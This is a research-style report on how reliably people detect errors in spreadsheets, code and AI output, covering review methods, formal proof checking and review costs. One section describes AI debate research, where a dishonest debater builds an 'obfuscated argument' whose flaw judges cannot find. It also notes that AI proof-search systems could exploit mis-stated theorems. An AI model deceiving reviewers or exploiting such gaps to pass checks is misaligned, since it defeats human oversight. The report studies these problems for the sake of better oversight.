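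Which errors reviewers miss also depends on their experience. In Bishop and McDaid's experiment, professionals corrected a larger share of formula errors than of data entry errors. They did significantly better than students on formulas and broken rules, but not on data entry or clerical errors. In a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, however, people who knew spreadsheets well found no more formula errors than novices. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the earlier study may have misjudged expertise because it relied on people's own reports. Their professionals also had no time limit, while the students had a 60-minute class, but the professionals finished sooner, averaging 28 minutes to the students' 36.

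The detection rate for clerical errors can depend heavily on instructions. Howe and Simkin told their students that the workbook might contain spelling errors, and the students found 66% of the clerical errors. Bishop and McDaid's participants showed little interest in clerical errors, and most of the professionals considered them irrelevant. A low rate may therefore mean that people didn't regard something as an error, rather than that they couldn't see it.

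### Where reviewers look

Bishop and McDaid also recorded which cells people selected and for how long. *Spreadsheet End-User Behaviour Analysis* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008) reports that more people inspected formulas than data, and that they paid the most attention to totals and bottom-line figures. They paid less attention to formulas that displayed text than to those that displayed numbers.

In a row or column of equivalent formulas, people checked the first cell, but far fewer checked the rest. The professionals did this too, though less than the students. Checking only the first cell saves time when the formulas are copies, but it makes an error in the middle of the row easy to miss. This habit would be risky with an AI agent's workbook if the agent had written each formula separately, and a reviewer can't tell whether it did from the first cell alone.

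People who checked more cells corrected more errors, and the share of cells checked accounted for about 60% of the variation in performance. Part of this relationship is automatic, because participants had to edit a cell to correct it, and the researchers counted every edited cell as checked. They also counted any cell selected for more than 0.3 seconds, although 0.3 seconds is too short to check a long formula properly.

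Reviewers can look at an error and still miss it. One formula was supposed to display "Exceeds Limit" when expenses passed $70,000, the figure given in the spreadsheet's instructions, but it used 7,000. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Bishop and McDaid found that nearly all the professionals looked at the cell exactly twice, and that nobody made the right correction on the second look. Even those who succeeded spent only about 14 seconds on it the first time. The researchers suggest that the professionals understood the formula's logic so easily that they didn't examine the number. The study had only 13 professionals, so this may not be a general pattern, but expertise could plausibly work against a reviewer in this way.

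Another formula took its value from the wrong cell on a different worksheet. Most of the professionals noticed the error, but 38% corrected the formula and 46% replaced it with another wrong one. A test that asked them only to mark faulty cells would have put their success rate at about 84%. An AI user who spots a mistake could also introduce a new one when fixing it by hand.

### Errors that people leave in their own work

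Allwood's 1984 study shows how checking one's own work changes the mix of errors that remains. He had students think aloud while solving statistics problems and recorded 327 errors. Panko gives the results for each type:

| Type of error | Share of all errors | Share caught while working | Share of the errors that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution, such as a wrong calculation | About 60% | 83% | 29% |
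| Wrong solution method or other mathematical thinking | About 25% | 48% for methods, 25% for the rest | 40% |
| Skipped step | 9% | 0% | 29% |

Students caught most of their calculation mistakes without prompting but never noticed that they had skipped a step. Skipped steps therefore made up a small share of the errors students made but a large share of those left in the finished solutions. There were only about 30 skipped steps, so the true detection rate could be as high as 10%, which is still far below the rates for other kinds of error.

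The students were checking themselves, however, and another reader might have noticed a gap that its author did not.

The differences were smaller when Teo and Tan's students changed the inputs in their own spreadsheets. According to Powell and colleagues, the students corrected 39% of their mechanical errors and 30% of their logic and omission errors. New errors increased omissions the most.

Omissions can account for many faulty spreadsheets, even when experienced people build them. In Brown and Gould's experiment, nine experienced developers built 27 spreadsheets. Panko reports that 44% contained errors if omissions weren't counted and 63% if they were, so about five spreadsheets were wrong only because something was missing.

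### What working together changes

Groups reduce some kinds of error much more than others. Panko and Halverson (1996), in *Are Two Heads Better than One (At Reducing Spreadsheet Errors)?*, had 132 business students build an income statement alone, in pairs or in groups of four. Members of each group worked on one spreadsheet at the same time. People working alone made errors in 5.6% of cells, pairs in 3.8% and groups of four in 1.9%. Only the groups of four did significantly better than individuals, and 64% of their spreadsheets still contained an error.

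The groups were very good at avoiding omissions and fairly good at avoiding Eureka errors. A group can avoid an omission if just one person remembers the missing item. If someone asks "Aren't there two people in the crew?", the others can reread the written task and see that the person is right.

Groups were not good at avoiding Cassandra errors, which are hard to prove even after someone notices them. A member who sees one still has to convince the others, and the group may side with the confident majority instead. This is another reason to investigate every finding rather than vote on it.

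Groups also caught fewer mechanical errors than Panko and Halverson had expected. A second person should catch most typing mistakes, since two people are unlikely to make the same one at the same moment, but only one member typed, the slips happened quickly, and the others were often looking away. Someone watching an AI agent fill in a spreadsheet might miss slips for the same reason, although none of the experiments covered here tested this. Reading the finished formulas would at least let reviewers work at their own pace.

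This experiment measured errors that groups avoided or fixed while building a spreadsheet, not errors they found in someone else's work. Bishop and McDaid estimated how much pooling would help later review by combining their students' results in every possible group of three. On average, the groups would have corrected 81% of the errors, compared with 58% for individuals. If the students had missed errors independently, the groups would have corrected 93%, so these students, like Panko's, tended to miss the same errors.

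### From spreadsheets to AI output

Experiments on AI output have not produced a comparable ranking. Zhou and colleagues' study was too small to rank its nine types of error. The clearest hints concern omissions, which every AI reviewer in Litvak's test and many of Ought's judges missed, but neither test measured how often people notice something missing from AI output.

Even if people are as good at detecting each type of error in AI output as in spreadsheets, their average detection rate could differ because the mix of errors differs. In one of Panko and Halverson's experiments, 45% of errors were logic errors, 31% were omissions and 23% were mechanical. Suppose reviewers find 90% of mechanical errors, 60% of logic errors and 30% of omissions. These rates are invented, but their order is the usual one. Reviewers would then find about 58% of all errors. If an AI system made the same logic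 errors and omissions but no mechanical errors, there would be fewer errors, but reviewers would find only about 48% of them.

Domain errors may be a particular problem for people who use AI because they don't know the subject themselves. Someone who asks an AI system for a tax calculation because they don't know the tax rules may not notice that the method is wrong, even if every step is easy to read.

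The table gives the available measurements for people. The rates come from different tasks and reviewers, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Type of error | Measured detection | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Typing and pointing errors in short formulas | Close to 90% (Panko) | Spreadsheets |
| Execution errors | 69% (Aurigemma and Panko) | Spreadsheets, accidental errors |
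| Planning errors | 48% (Aurigemma and Panko) | Spreadsheets, accidental errors |
| Data entry errors | 63% to 72% (Bishop and McDaid; Howe and Simkin) | Spreadsheets |
| Formula errors | 54% to 63% for students, 79% for professionals (Bishop and McDaid; Howe and Simkin) | Spreadsheets |
| Number stored as text | 15% (Anderson) | Spreadsheets |
| Omissions in someone else's work | Much lower than for other types (Panko) | Spreadsheets |
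| Skipped steps in one's own work | None of about 30 (Allwood) | Statistics problems on paper |
| Cassandra errors | No detection rate; groups were poor at avoiding them (Panko and Halverson) | Spreadsheets, during construction |
| Nine types of planted error in maths solutions | 71% to 82% overall with plain text (Zhou and colleagues) | AI output |
| Plausible wrong answers about a document | 74% with the full article, 41% with an AI explanation (Irons and colleagues) | AI output |

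## Errors that no single step contains

Omissions are hard to detect partly because every step in the finished work may be correct. When Panko's students forgot that the wall crew had two members, a reviewer could have checked every cell they wrote without making a mistake and still approved the bid.

Anyone who accepts an answer after checking its steps relies on three claims:

- Each result follows from its inputs.
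- Each starting input is true, and means the same thing wherever the work uses it.
- The steps together answer the question somebody asked.

An answer is right if each step produces the correct result from its inputs, the inputs are correct and used consistently, and the steps together answer the question that was asked. Checking a step tests the first condition, but reviewers can overlook errors, as people in the spreadsheet experiments did about 40% of the time. The second condition fails when a figure comes from a bad source, or when two distant steps take it to mean different things. The third fails when something is missing or the author misunderstood the task. Reading the steps more carefully won't test the third condition, because none of them contains the task.

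### The wall bid without the second worker

This is the brick bid as a student who forgot the second worker would calculate it, beside the correct results:

| Step | Calculation without the crew size | Result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per person | 3 days × 8 hours | 24 | 24 |
| Crew hours | Missing | None | 48 |
| Pay | 24 × $10 | $240 | $480 |
| Fringe benefits | 20% of $240 | $48 | $96 |
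| Labour cost | $240 + $48 | $288 | $576 |
| Wall volume | 20 × 6 × 2 feet | 240 cubic feet | 240 cubic feet |
| Brick cost | 240 × $2 | $480 | $480 |
| Total cost | $288 + $480 | $768 | $1,056 |
| Markup | 30% of $768 | $230.40 | $316.80 |
| Bid | $768 + $230.40 | $998.40 | $1,372.80 |

Nine of the ten calculations are still there, and each follows from its inputs. The nine starting figures they use all match the task. Yet the bid is $374.40 too low, and a builder who won the job at this price would lose $57.60.

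A reviewer can catch the mistake by going through the problem statement and checking that the spreadsheet uses each fact, because the spreadsheet never uses the crew of two. Checking the spreadsheet's figures against the task would miss the mistake, since the three days, eight hours and $10 all match. The reviewer also has to check what each number stands for, because the faulty bid already contains a 2 for the wall's thickness and another for the price of brick.

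An independent estimate would also work. Before opening the spreadsheet, the reviewer could reason that two people working three days is 48 hours, so labor at $12 an hour with benefits costs almost $600. Brick costs about $500, which brings the total to about $1,100, and adding 30% gives a little over $1,400. A bid of $998 is far enough from this to need an explanation. But a rough estimate won't catch small omissions. Leaving out the fringe benefits, for example, lowers the bid to $1,248, only 9% below the right answer.

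The reviewer making the estimate may also forget the second worker. If reviewers forgot as often as Panko's students did, about 15% of their estimates would repeat the mistake and seem to confirm the bid.

A clearer label can sometimes turn an omission into an error that a reviewer can see in one step. The task gives the wage as $10 per hour per person. Multiplying that by 24 hours gives $240 per person, which leads to a labour cost of $288 per person, and it makes no sense to add that to a brick cost in plain dollars. The reviewer can see this mismatch only if the author keeps the words "per person" from the task, because the step looks fine if the cell is labelled just "Pay".

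Panko argued in 2008 that a reviewer who looks only at the spreadsheet is unlikely to detect omissions, and should also examine the requirements and the design. He based this advice on the kinds of error people make and had not measured how much it would help, but the wall bid shows why it makes sense.

### Correct steps that give a wrong answer

Misreading a problem can add steps instead of leaving them out. The task asks for bids on two options, lava rock or brick, and then describes the crews that will build "both walls". A hurried reader could think the customer wants two walls and add the bids, for a total of $3,057.60. Both bids and the sum are correct. Checking the numbers against the task wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they all match. To catch it, the reviewer has to remember that the customer will choose only one wall.

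When several steps share a wrong input, they can seem to confirm each other. Suppose the wage in the task is out of date and the crew now earns $12 an hour. Both bids would be $149.76 too low, but they would include the same labour cost, and the $312 difference between them would still be right. Five people who each reviewed a different part of the work might all take the wage as given. Separate copies of an AI model would have the same problem if they all worked from one outdated document. To catch the error, somebody has to compare the wage with a source outside the work, such as the payroll.

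Assumptions can also conflict between distant steps. A longer version of the bid might include scaffolding, hired by the day, on another sheet. The labour sheet is based on two people finishing in three days, and the scaffolding sheet on one person taking six. Each assumption is reasonable and gives 48 hours of work, but they can't both be true. If the crew of two is right, the bid includes three unneeded days of scaffolding hire.

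Reviewers of program code often miss defects that no single part of the code contains. *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, by Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, analyses the hard-to-find defects from an inspection experiment and describes many of them as "delocalised", meaning that the information a reviewer needs to recognise the defect is spread through the program. Object-oriented code is made of many units that call one another, so understanding one line may require reading several other places. Dividing a program this way can make each unit short but put the context it depends on elsewhere.

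Hurried reading probably doesn't explain the missed defects. *Practical Code Inspection for Object-Oriented Systems*, by the same researchers, describes three experiments in which students inspected Java code at about 100 lines an hour, close to published industrial rates. The students had at least two years of programming experience but had never inspected code, so trained inspectors might do better. The analysis also can't show how many of the hard defects people would have found if all the relevant code had been in one place.

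Splitting a task into subtasks can leave out the question that matters. In Xu and colleagues' study, the model turned a conversation containing a malicious link into subtasks about gardening. Similarly, if a manager asked whether the wall bid was safe to send, an AI system might divide this into whether the labour cost, the brick cost and the markup were right. Reviewers could answer yes to all three without anyone asking whether two people can build the wall in three days.

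### Making the whole a step of its own

An obvious response is to add a step for checking the whole argument. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, added one while testing AI debate with people as the debaters and judges. The debaters supported their answers with smaller claims, and each round focused on one of them. A dishonest debater could make claims that were each correct but misleading together, leaving the opponent no false claim to attack. The team therefore added a question to each round about which answer the claims supported, so that the opponent could challenge their overall implication.

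For the wall bid, the extra question could be "If labour costs $288 and brick costs $480, is $768 the full cost of the job?" A reviewer needs the original task to answer this and may notice the second worker when rereading it.

In principle, asking whether each claim follows from the ones below it can catch these errors. If every claim does, the claims at the bottom are all true, and the top claim answers the original question, then the answer must be right. But people can misjudge whether a claim follows. When Ought asked judges this kind of question about film reviews, they often overlooked missing evidence. Long arguments have a further problem, which Barnes and Christiano could not solve.

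### When nobody can locate the flaw

In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater gives a long argument in which a few steps are wrong. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. Unlike the error in the missing worker example, these errors are in particular steps, and a reviewer with unlimited time would find them.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test proves that it is the product of smaller numbers, but finding those numbers is far harder. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factors because it has none below some value and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which could also find the factors. The debater can split each range again, and the opponent has the same difficulty at every level. Almost every small range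 that a judge checks will contain no factors.

Spot checks do little to expose such an argument. Suppose it has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding the error. If the judge initially put the chance that the argument is sound at 50%, and the chance that it has one wrong step at 50%, finding 20 correct steps would raise the first estimate to only 50.5%.

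Barnes and Christiano didn't think the RSA example would defeat a debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so a failure to find the false claim doesn't show that the argument is sound. They were more worried about the physics questions in their experiments. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every one of these questions, and there was no reliable way to distinguish it from an honest one.

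Honest arguments were also long. Two of the team's examples had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument laid out. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on one of the final claims, and the team thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

One study of debate concludes that a long argument is trustworthy only if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only when it has many. The study reports what debaters were able to do but doesn't measure how often flawed arguments fooled judges, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it would be.

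### Estimating how likely a flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge. The prover is rewarded only if it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error, and the reward is larger when the error is larger.

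Suppose there are ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system can identify it. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still reject the main claim, because it gives zero probability to all ten being true. To gain much, the prover must find a subclaim for which 90% is badly wrong. It can only guess, and will usually pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by ten percentage points. If it hides the flaw again at the next level, the estimate will be off by at most one point, so the prover gains very little by hiding a flaw.

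The drawback is that some correct arguments lose too. Honest provers need a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend too heavily on small doubts about its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ, which is low for stable arguments. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being judged wrongly, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of changing.

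Their example is a claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of studies do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. The wall bid is much less stable, because an error in any of its ten calculations can spoil the result. If each calculation has a 1% chance of being wrong, the bid's chance can be as high as 10%, so ρ is 10, the highest possible value for ten subclaims. The method takes less work than checking the whole argument only when ρ is much lower than the number of subclaims. It therefore suits conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence better than it suits calculations.

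Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the prover's argument is unstable. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but not too much more if each claim has few subclaims. An honest prover can also win if it knows the answers to its subclaims and has a stable way to split the problem. These theorems are about idealised debaters, so they don't show how well people would judge the final questions. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the researchers later found and fixed the mistake.

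### A proof with every step checked

Computer-checked proof takes stepwise checking as far as it can go. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that every step in a formal proof goes back to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that a computer normally checks them. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and Mathlib is its main library of definitions and theorems.

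On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI system. It has 17 million lines. At 100 lines an hour, the pace of a careful code inspection, one person would need 170,000 hours to read it, or about 85 working years.

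Computers checked the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) announced that both the statement and the proof were correct. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that one independently written checker went through all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the release's main theorems depend on and found no errors. Using several checkers matters because Lean has had a bug that could have let a false proof through. Two of the other checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

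Nobody had to understand the argument first. Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers, dated 22 November, still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not fully prove.

The checkers can't establish that the theorem in the file is what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib states the hypothesis formally in one sentence: if the zeta function is zero at a number *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* puts the release's main statements at nineteen lines in total. People have to read those lines and check that the definitions behind them are right.

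The condition that *s* is not 1 shows how easily a statement can go wrong. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Lean's version has an arbitrary one there. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, recall that the first formal statement left out the condition. If the arbitrary value had been zero, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The value is about −0.977, so the omission did no harm. Loeffler and Stoll warn that AI systems searching for proofs could exploit mistakes of this kind.

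Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a simpler example. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. A version that also allows zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement. Nobody could prove that version, so a statement that claims too little is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. If someone wrote that the exponent must be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would cover no cases, and a computer would quickly verify it.

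Sometimes the part that people must read is itself long. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a branch of algebra. About 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library determine what the theorem means. According to the Xena post, its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked a key part of these definitions. The best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that the proof succeeded.

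A formal proof can also leave out a paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume it did.

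People had good reasons to trust the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it, and two programs confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the Mathlib files used in the check were identical to the official copies, so nobody had changed the definitions.

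Few everyday tasks have a short statement that experts have already examined. To prove the wall bid correct, someone would first have to turn the written task into a formula. If that person forgot the second worker, a computer could prove that the spreadsheet matched the formula, but the bid would still be wrong at $998.40.

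## When stepwise review pays: cost, machine help and training

Few people will turn a budget or a bid into a formal proof, so most AI output still needs a human reader, and somebody has to decide how much reading it deserves. A short formula helps with that decision. Take a piece of work with *n* steps, a step error rate of *e*, and a reviewer who finds and corrects a share *d* of the errors. The expected number of errors left after review is

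*n* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

Multiplying the first two terms gives the average number of errors before review, and the third term is the share that the reviewer misses. With 25 steps, an error rate of 2% per step and a detection rate of 60%, a piece of work has on average 0.5 errors before review and 0.2 after it, or one remaining error for every five pieces.

Splitting the work more finely can change all three numbers:

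| Work | Errors before review | Detection rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps, 2% error rate | 0.5 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 50 steps, 2% error rate | 1.0 | 60% | 0.4 |
| 50 steps, 2% error rate | 1.0 | 80% | 0.2 |
| 50 steps, 1% error rate | 0.5 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 50 steps, 1% error rate | 0.5 | 70% | 0.15 |

If doubling the number of steps leaves the error rate per step unchanged, reviewers have to find 80% of the errors to leave no more undetected than before. Panko's groups of three did so, but his students working alone averaged 63%. If the error rate per step halves, the total number of errors stays the same, so any rise in the detection rate leaves fewer undetected.

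The second case is probably closer to the truth, because an author who forgets the wall crew's second member makes that mistake once, whether the bid has ten formulas or twenty. But the extra joins could add a few errors.

Splitting may help more by preventing mistakes than by making them easier to find. In Kruck's experiment, students who received advice on layout, formulas or testing made about 30% fewer errors. In the 25-step example, a reduction of that size would leave 0.14 errors if the reviewer still found 60% of them. Without the reduction, the reviewer would have to find 72% to get the same result.

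Errors that lie in no step limit what this kind of review can do. Spreadsheet error rates usually count omissions along with other errors, so *e* already includes them. If reading the steps never reveals a share *s* of the errors, the number left becomes

*n* × *e* × [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)]

where *d* now applies only to errors in steps. With *s* at 20%, the 25-step example leaves 0.26 errors, and even perfect checking of every step would leave 0.1. The limit can be much higher. Panko reports that omissions made up 53% of the errors in his study of the wall problem with Sprague. If no cell gave any of them away, a flawless reading of every spreadsheet would still have left more than half of the errors.

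### What careful reading costs

Panko expects that spreadsheet developers will have to spend 20% to 40% of their development resources on testing. He bases this on testing at software companies. In a survey of 84 projects at 27 organisations, testing took 27% to 34% of total resources, and every respondent thought it should have had more. Microsoft's teams later reported spending 40% to 60% of their working time on testing.

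In his recommendations on testing, Panko cites evidence that several rounds of testing cut the share of faulty lines in programs from 2–5% to 0.1–0.3%. Three rounds that each caught 60% of the remaining errors would take a 2% error rate down to 0.13%. Real programs probably need more rounds, because the errors left after the first are harder to find. Spreadsheet developers seldom do comparable testing. When researchers asked some of them whether they spent 20% to 40% of their time on testing, the typical reply was that this would be crazy.

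Panko estimates that testing takes 20% to 40% of the whole job, which adds between a quarter and two-thirds to the time spent building. A financial model that takes an expert five hours to build would therefore need another 1.25 to 3.3 hours of testing. An AI agent may build the same model in a few minutes, but testing it takes just as long unless the agent makes fewer errors or produces work that is easier to check. Setting review time as a fixed fraction of the agent's working time would therefore leave too little time to read most of the work.

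A spreadsheet's length adds less to review time if its author copies formulas. In a sample of 50 working spreadsheets, Powell and colleagues counted a median of 1,294 formulas, but only 105 or 193 separately written ones, depending on the counting program. At a careful pace of 100 an hour, one person could inspect those in one to two hours. If an agent wrote all 1,294 separately, the same workbook would take 13 hours. The largest number of separately written formulas in any workbook was 1,685 by one count and 4,081 by the other, which would take 17 to 41 hours to inspect.

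Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour. Reading the 25-step example takes 15 minutes, so it costs $15. The reviewer finds 0.3 errors on average, which works out to $50 per error found. That is well worth paying for the wall bid, where forgetting one worker lowers the price by $374.40.

If the work is split into 50 steps that contain the same 0.5 errors, and each step takes as long to read as before, the review costs another $15. If detection rises from 60% to 70%, the reviewer finds 0.05 more errors, at $300 each. The same $15 could pay for a second reviewer of the original version. In the earlier example with four easy and four hard errors, a second reviewer raises detection from 63% to 75%, at about $240 per extra error. Finer steps therefore have to raise detection by about 12 percentage points to match a second reviewer. The required gain is smaller if people read simple steps faster, which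 is likely.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Nobody knows the error rate or the detection rate for a particular piece of work, but the overlap between two separate reviews gives an estimate of how many errors remain, as described earlier. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked animals in a second catch.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors and another finds 10, with 6 in common:

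| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 6 | 6 |
| First reviewer missed it | 4 | Unknown |

The second reviewer found half of the 12 errors the first reviewer found, so the second reviewer's total of 10 implies that there are 20 errors in all. Together the two reviewers have found 16, so 4 remain. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) derives the same result from the table. If the reviewers' findings are independent, the two numbers on one diagonal have the same product as the two on the other. Six times the number of errors both reviewers missed must therefore equal 6 × 4, which means they both missed 4.

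This estimate assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. In the earlier example with four easy and four hard errors, it gave a total of a little over six instead of eight, but the gap can be much larger. Suppose a document has 8 easy errors and 24 hard ones, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each easy error and a 19% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each reviewer would find 11 errors, with 6 in common, and the method would again give a total of about 20. The two reviewers would have found 16 errors between them, so the estimate would suggest that about 4 remain, when 16 actually do.

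Studies of software inspection have found this bias in practice. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report that the method underestimates the remaining faults because software doesn't fully meet its assumptions, and they propose correcting the estimate with a factor based on experience. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) compared estimates from several versions of the method with the actual number of defects in requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. They recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

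A poor estimate of the total number of defects can still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger give the example of a company that wants its inspections to find at least 57% of defects. Inspectors find 20 of 30, but the company estimates the total at 24. It calculates that they found 83% rather than 67%, and correctly accepts the document because both figures are above 57%. If the inspectors had found only 16, the same underestimate would have led to the wrong decision. The company would have calculated 67% when the true figure was 53%, and accepted a document that should have gone back.

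In simulations with 30 defects and two inspectors, El-Emam and Laitenberger found that a formula by Chapman, which corrects for small numbers, led to better decisions than never inspecting anything twice. For the example above, it gives a total of about 19. With two reviewers, it is safest to treat the result as a minimum, so an estimate of many remaining errors is a good reason to keep looking, but an estimate of none is weak evidence that the work is clean. Panko notes that in none of the field inspections of working spreadsheets he reviewed did several people report their findings separately, so nobody could estimate how many errors they missed.

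### What auditing software finds

Software can search a spreadsheet for suspicious cells in seconds. Powell and colleagues built an auditing protocol around two such programs. XL Analyst checks the whole workbook for warning signs, such as numbers stored as text. Spreadsheet Professional draws the maps of labels, numbers and copied formulas described earlier and runs 25 automated tests for conditions such as a formula that refers to a blank cell.

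The protocol has eleven steps. The auditor runs both programs, records what each worksheet is for and which functions it uses, and then looks for errors in a fixed order, starting with XL Analyst's warnings and moving on to the maps, the automated tests and every formula not yet examined. The auditor then changes some inputs to see whether the outputs respond sensibly. The remaining steps are mostly record-keeping.

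The auditors, mostly business and engineering students, found 483 separate errors in 47 of the 50 spreadsheets. The table shows what led them to each type of error. The totals in the bottom row are sums of the rows above and differ by up to three from the totals in the paper.

| Type of error | Maps | Automated tests | XL Analyst | Reading formulas | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number typed into a formula | 93 | 56 | 6 | 27 | 182 |
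| Reference to the wrong cell | 40 | 83 | 8 | 28 | 159 |
| Wrong logic | 59 | 24 | 0 | 23 | 106 |
| Copying mistake | 11 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 17 |
| Omission | 8 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| Wrong input data | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| All | 214 | 169 | 14 | 86 | 483 |

The maps did best, revealing 44% of the errors with few false alarms. They expose breaks in a pattern, so a number typed over one formula in a row of copies stands out at once. Reading the formulas uncovered only 18%, partly because it came after the software, when fewer errors were left to find. Changing the inputs was relatively ineffective, although Powell and colleagues had expected it to work well.

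These figures are shares of the errors found, not detection rates, because nobody knew how many errors the spreadsheets contained. Only 13 of the 483 errors (3%) were omissions, compared with 31% or more in Panko's experiments, which suggests that the auditors missed many omissions. Working spreadsheets may contain fewer of them, but the auditors also had no written task to compare the work with and could not ask the developers questions. Another 182 of the errors were numbers typed into formulas, which other researchers count as a risky practice rather than a wrong result.

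Aurigemma and Panko also object that the auditors worked too fast, averaging 3.25 hours per spreadsheet. The objection seems weak for a typical spreadsheet, whose 193 separate formulas would take about two hours to check at the recommended pace. It is stronger for the largest spreadsheets, since no audit took longer than 15.3 hours.

Of the 62,719 flags raised by Spreadsheet Professional's automated tests, 90% were false alarms, and the tests still missed 64% of the cells that the auditors classed as wrong. Powell and colleagues nevertheless believe that auditing software is far more effective than reading alone. They may be right, but their study had no comparison group that worked without the software.

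In Anderson's experiment, eleven auditing programs caught an average of 27% of the 15 planted errors, while people caught 37%. The programs did much better than people on numbers stored as text and on the date problem, but much worse on wrong ranges and mistakes in the order of operations. They caught no mistyped data.

Programs and people tend to miss different errors, so they work well together. If their results on each of Anderson's errors were independent, one person and one average program would together catch about 54%. Two people would catch about 55%. A program worse than a person can therefore add almost as much as a second person, provided the user recognises its correct warnings and keeps looking for what it missed.

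Error-checking programs did worse on accidental errors. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection*, Aurigemma and Panko (2014) had five students run Excel's error checker and the flagging tests in Spreadsheet Professional on the 44 student spreadsheets described earlier. The testers knew where every error was and only had to judge whether the programs had flagged it usefully. They recorded 5 useful flags out of 970 opportunities, all from the same tester, and the paper reports that the programs did very poorly on every category of error. Human reviewers, who didn't know where the errors were, had found 54 of the 97 errors.

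Two differences help explain the contrast with Powell's results. Aurigemma and Panko didn't test the maps, which had revealed the most errors in the working spreadsheets. Most of their students' errors were also planning mistakes, and a rule-based program has no way to detect that a well-formed formula does the wrong calculation. Panko makes the same point about omissions, because an author who forgets a cost item doesn't leave a blank row for it.

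### When the tool finds some of the errors

Software that finds some errors can make people worse at finding the rest. In *Spreadsheet Debugging*, Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues asked 59 people recruited online to look for faulty formulas in a project cost estimate. The spreadsheet had nine, and the experimenters set up a tool to highlight four of them and no correct cells. One group worked without the tool, and another used it. A third also used it, but had to tick a box acknowledging its limits before starting and saw a reminder when they tried to finish.

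| Group | Faults found, out of 9 | Correct cells marked as wrong | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 5.60 | 2.40 | 11.3 minutes |
| Tool | 4.05 | 0.05 | 6.4 minutes |
| Tool with warnings | 6.26 | 3.15 | 10.9 minutes |

Almost everyone in the second group found the four highlighted faults and stopped. They were very confident that the tool had helped them find all the faulty cells. A user manual had told both tool groups that the tool might miss some faults, but this apparently made little difference. Warnings during the task did make a difference, and 57% of the people who saw the final reminder went back to the spreadsheet.

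The experiment was deliberately designed to be difficult for the tool, which missed most of the faults. The warnings only brought people back to about the level of those with no tool, since the difference between 6.26 and 5.60 was not statistically significant. The warned group raised slightly more false alarms and took about as long as the group with no tool, while the people who trusted the tool too much were the only ones who saved time.

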